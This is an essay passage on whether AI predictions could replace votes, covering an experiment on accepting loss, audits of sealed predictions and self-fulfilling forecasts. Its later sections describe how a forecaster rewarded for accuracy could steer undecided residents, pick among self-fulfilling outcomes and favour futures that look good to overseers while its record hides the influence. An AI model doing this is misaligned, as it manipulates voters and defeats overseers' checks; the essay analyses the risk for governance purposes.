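In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make losing a vote easier to accept. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before voting, about half spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen separately, saw a chart of other participants arranged by their predicted support for each proposal, and could listen to those people describe relevant experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision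 had gone against them.

Among people who had not done the interview, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It also seemed to make them more willing to abide by the decision, but that effect was smaller (0.34) and less certain. The interview made people feel more heard but reduced the chart's effect on trust by 0.53, to about 0.18. The researchers suggest that people who had done the interview were more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively to losing.

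The experiment suggests that hearing from the people on the other side can make defeat easier to accept, and a town could offer that after any decision. But all the participants voted, and one of them said, "my vote counted just as much as everyone else", which nobody could say after a prediction. The experiment therefore does not show that losers would accept a prediction in place of a vote.

More worryingly, the chart raised trust in results that Fulay and colleagues had fixed in advance. To make everyone lose, they selected the profiles in each person's chart so that the average predicted support matched the planned result. A supporter of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that opposed it, and an opponent saw a crowd that supported it. This is a sensible way to study losing, and the people in the charts were real. But one participant who wondered whether the percentages were real felt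 reassured after hearing their own recording among the profiles.

### Checking a vote that nobody held

After an ordinary election, rival parties can watch the count and demand a recount, but a prediction leaves no ballots to recount. Lazar and Manuali point out that losers could not rule out tampering with the model, and that people would have more reason to tamper with it when the stakes were higher. So even if the model were perfect, the residents might have no good reason to believe its prediction.

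The model's past record would help people check its predictions, but the record would become outdated as the town changed without holding new votes. A random audit would be a better check. The model's operators would seal each prediction before officials drew lots to decide whether to hold a binding vote on the same question. If officials held one vote for every ten predictions, nobody could know in advance which predictions they could safely falsify.

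Audits would take a long time to show that a model was accurate. A model that predicted the wrong winner 5% of the time would still have a 36% chance of passing 20 audits in a row. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, the town would need about 300 audits without a mistake. If it audited ten of its 100 decisions each year, that would take 30 years, and the operators would surely have replaced the model by then. Many of the audited votes would also be lopsided ones that any model could predict, so the results might be poor evidence of its accuracy in close contests.

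The predictions in these audits have to stay sealed until the vote is over. If residents see a prediction first, it may change how they vote, and the prediction might then match the result partly because it influenced the vote.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes what people do. Election forecasts have the same problem because some voters join the side that seems to be winning (the bandwagon effect) and others rally to the underdog. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon proved that a published election forecast can still be correct. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof.

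Let *p* be the published forecast of the share voting yes, and let *R*(*p*) be the share who actually vote yes after seeing it. The forecast comes true if *R*(*p*) = *p*. Simon assumed that *R* is continuous, which means that the vote never jumps when the forecast changes by a tiny amount. The proof looks at the difference *R*(*p*) − *p*:

1. If the forecast is 0%, the difference cannot be negative, because the vote cannot be lower than 0%.
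2. If the forecast is 100%, the difference cannot be positive, because the vote cannot be higher than 100%.
3. A continuous quantity that starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below must equal zero somewhere in between.
4. At that point *R*(*p*) = *p*, so the forecast confirms itself.

Votes come in whole numbers, so no real electorate responds to a forecast in a perfectly continuous way. But if small changes in the forecast change only a few votes, some forecast will be very nearly right.

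*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a model in which confident forecasts keep a favourite's supporters at home. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 80% lowers the chance to about 69%, which makes the forecast wrong, but a forecast of 73% is right because publishing it lowers the chance to about 73%.

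Simon proved that there is at least one self-confirming forecast, but there may be several. Suppose 1,000 residents will vote on the housing rule. Whatever the forecast, 450 will vote yes and 450 will vote no. The other 100 are followers who lean towards the predicted winner. None of them votes yes if the forecast yes vote is 48% or lower, and all of them do if it is 52% or higher. Between those levels, 25 more of them vote yes for each extra percentage point in the forecast.

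| Published forecast | Followers voting yes | Actual vote for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 45% |
| 47% | 0 | 45% |
| 49% | 25 | 47.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 51% | 75 | 52.5% |
| 53% | 100 | 55% |
| 55% | 100 | 55% |

Forecasts of 45%, 50% and 55% support for the rule would each come true if published. The rule fails if the forecaster publishes 45% and passes if the forecaster publishes 55%, so the forecaster can decide the outcome and still be exactly right.

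Suppose that without a forecast, 20 of the followers would vote yes and the rule would fail with 47%. If a forecaster honestly published 47%, the vote would fall to 45%, so the forecast would be two points too high. A forecaster who wanted the rule to pass could publish 55% and be right. The perfect model has the same problem. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the result that "a vote would have had", which is 47% if residents would have seen no forecast, but 45%, 50% or 55% if they would have seen one that came true.

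The forecaster has less room for choice when people react weakly to the forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives a condition under which only one forecast confirms itself. The town would have only one such forecast if a one-point change in the forecast never moved the vote by more than, say, 0.9 points. But between 48% and 52%, the followers move the vote by 2.5 points for each one-point change. The paper suggests that people might use such a forecaster only when there is a single self-confirming forecast and its result is desirable. That would be an odd rule for an election, because someone would have to decide beforehand which results were desirable.

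Continuity can also fail. Suppose the 100 followers prefer underdogs and vote yes if the forecast is 50% or lower and no if it is higher. The yes vote is then 55% or 45% respectively, so no forecast comes true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can still be accurate on average by choosing between forecasts at random. Here the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 50% and 50.1%. The average vote would be 50%, very close to the average forecast, but every forecast would miss by about five points. A town would need much more than accuracy on average to replace voting with a forecast.

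### When the forecaster also shapes opinion

So far the forecaster has influenced the vote only by publishing a number. An AI system could influence it much more if it also answered residents' questions about politics, summarised the news for them or decided which arguments they saw. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, such a system can become more accurate either by learning more about people as they are or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

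An example from Perdomo shows how much a forecaster can improve its accuracy by steering the outcome. The chance of an event stays within one percentage point of whatever the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces about 50%, the forecast is right on average but gives almost no information about what will happen, and its mean squared error is about 0.25. If the forecaster announces 100%, the event happens 99% of the time and the error falls to 0.01. A developer who rewarded a system only for accuracy would therefore reward it for pushing undecided people to one side, and either side would work equally well.

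*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a model whose predictions affect the world may end up selecting among several self-fulfilling outcomes, even if nobody intends it to. For example, it could predict that a share price will fall and so cause the sales that make it fall. If people tried to keep control by acting only on predictions they liked, the model would have an incentive to find futures that look good to them, and people are often poor judges of complicated plans.

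A record of accurate forecasts would not reveal the steering. Perdomo notes that when a predictor shapes events to fit its own forecasts, the data can look as if it had no influence. Researchers can detect the influence with an experiment, such as showing different forecasts to randomly chosen groups of residents and comparing how they vote. But the comparison requires real votes, or at least real answers, so a town that had replaced both with predictions could no longer make it.

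Competition might also help. Morgenstern saw that a single dominant forecast has more influence than several rival ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple model in which competition between just two firms offering identical services removes either firm's power to steer its users. But an official model that replaced elections would have no rival whose results counted. The town could at least forbid the company running the model from also running the assistants that residents use to follow politics.

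Forecasts do less harm when a vote follows them. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (Cerina and Rouméas, 2025) argues that the predictive power of detailed AI polls could be good for electoral democracy, and defends these polls against several objections, including the fear that someone could bias the forecasts to change how people vote. Its case is plausible for polls that inform voters, since rival pollsters can publish different numbers and the election will show who was wrong.

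An election is not a complete protection either. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* argues that both voting and deliberation depend on citizens having some control over their own political beliefs. If an assistant had spent a year persuading the town's undecided residents to support the housing rule, a referendum would record the views the assistant had given them. But the rule's opponents would still have a reason to try to change those residents' minds, and weeks to do it before the vote. If the council used the model instead, it could correctly predict that the rule would win and enact it on the day the persuasion succeeded.
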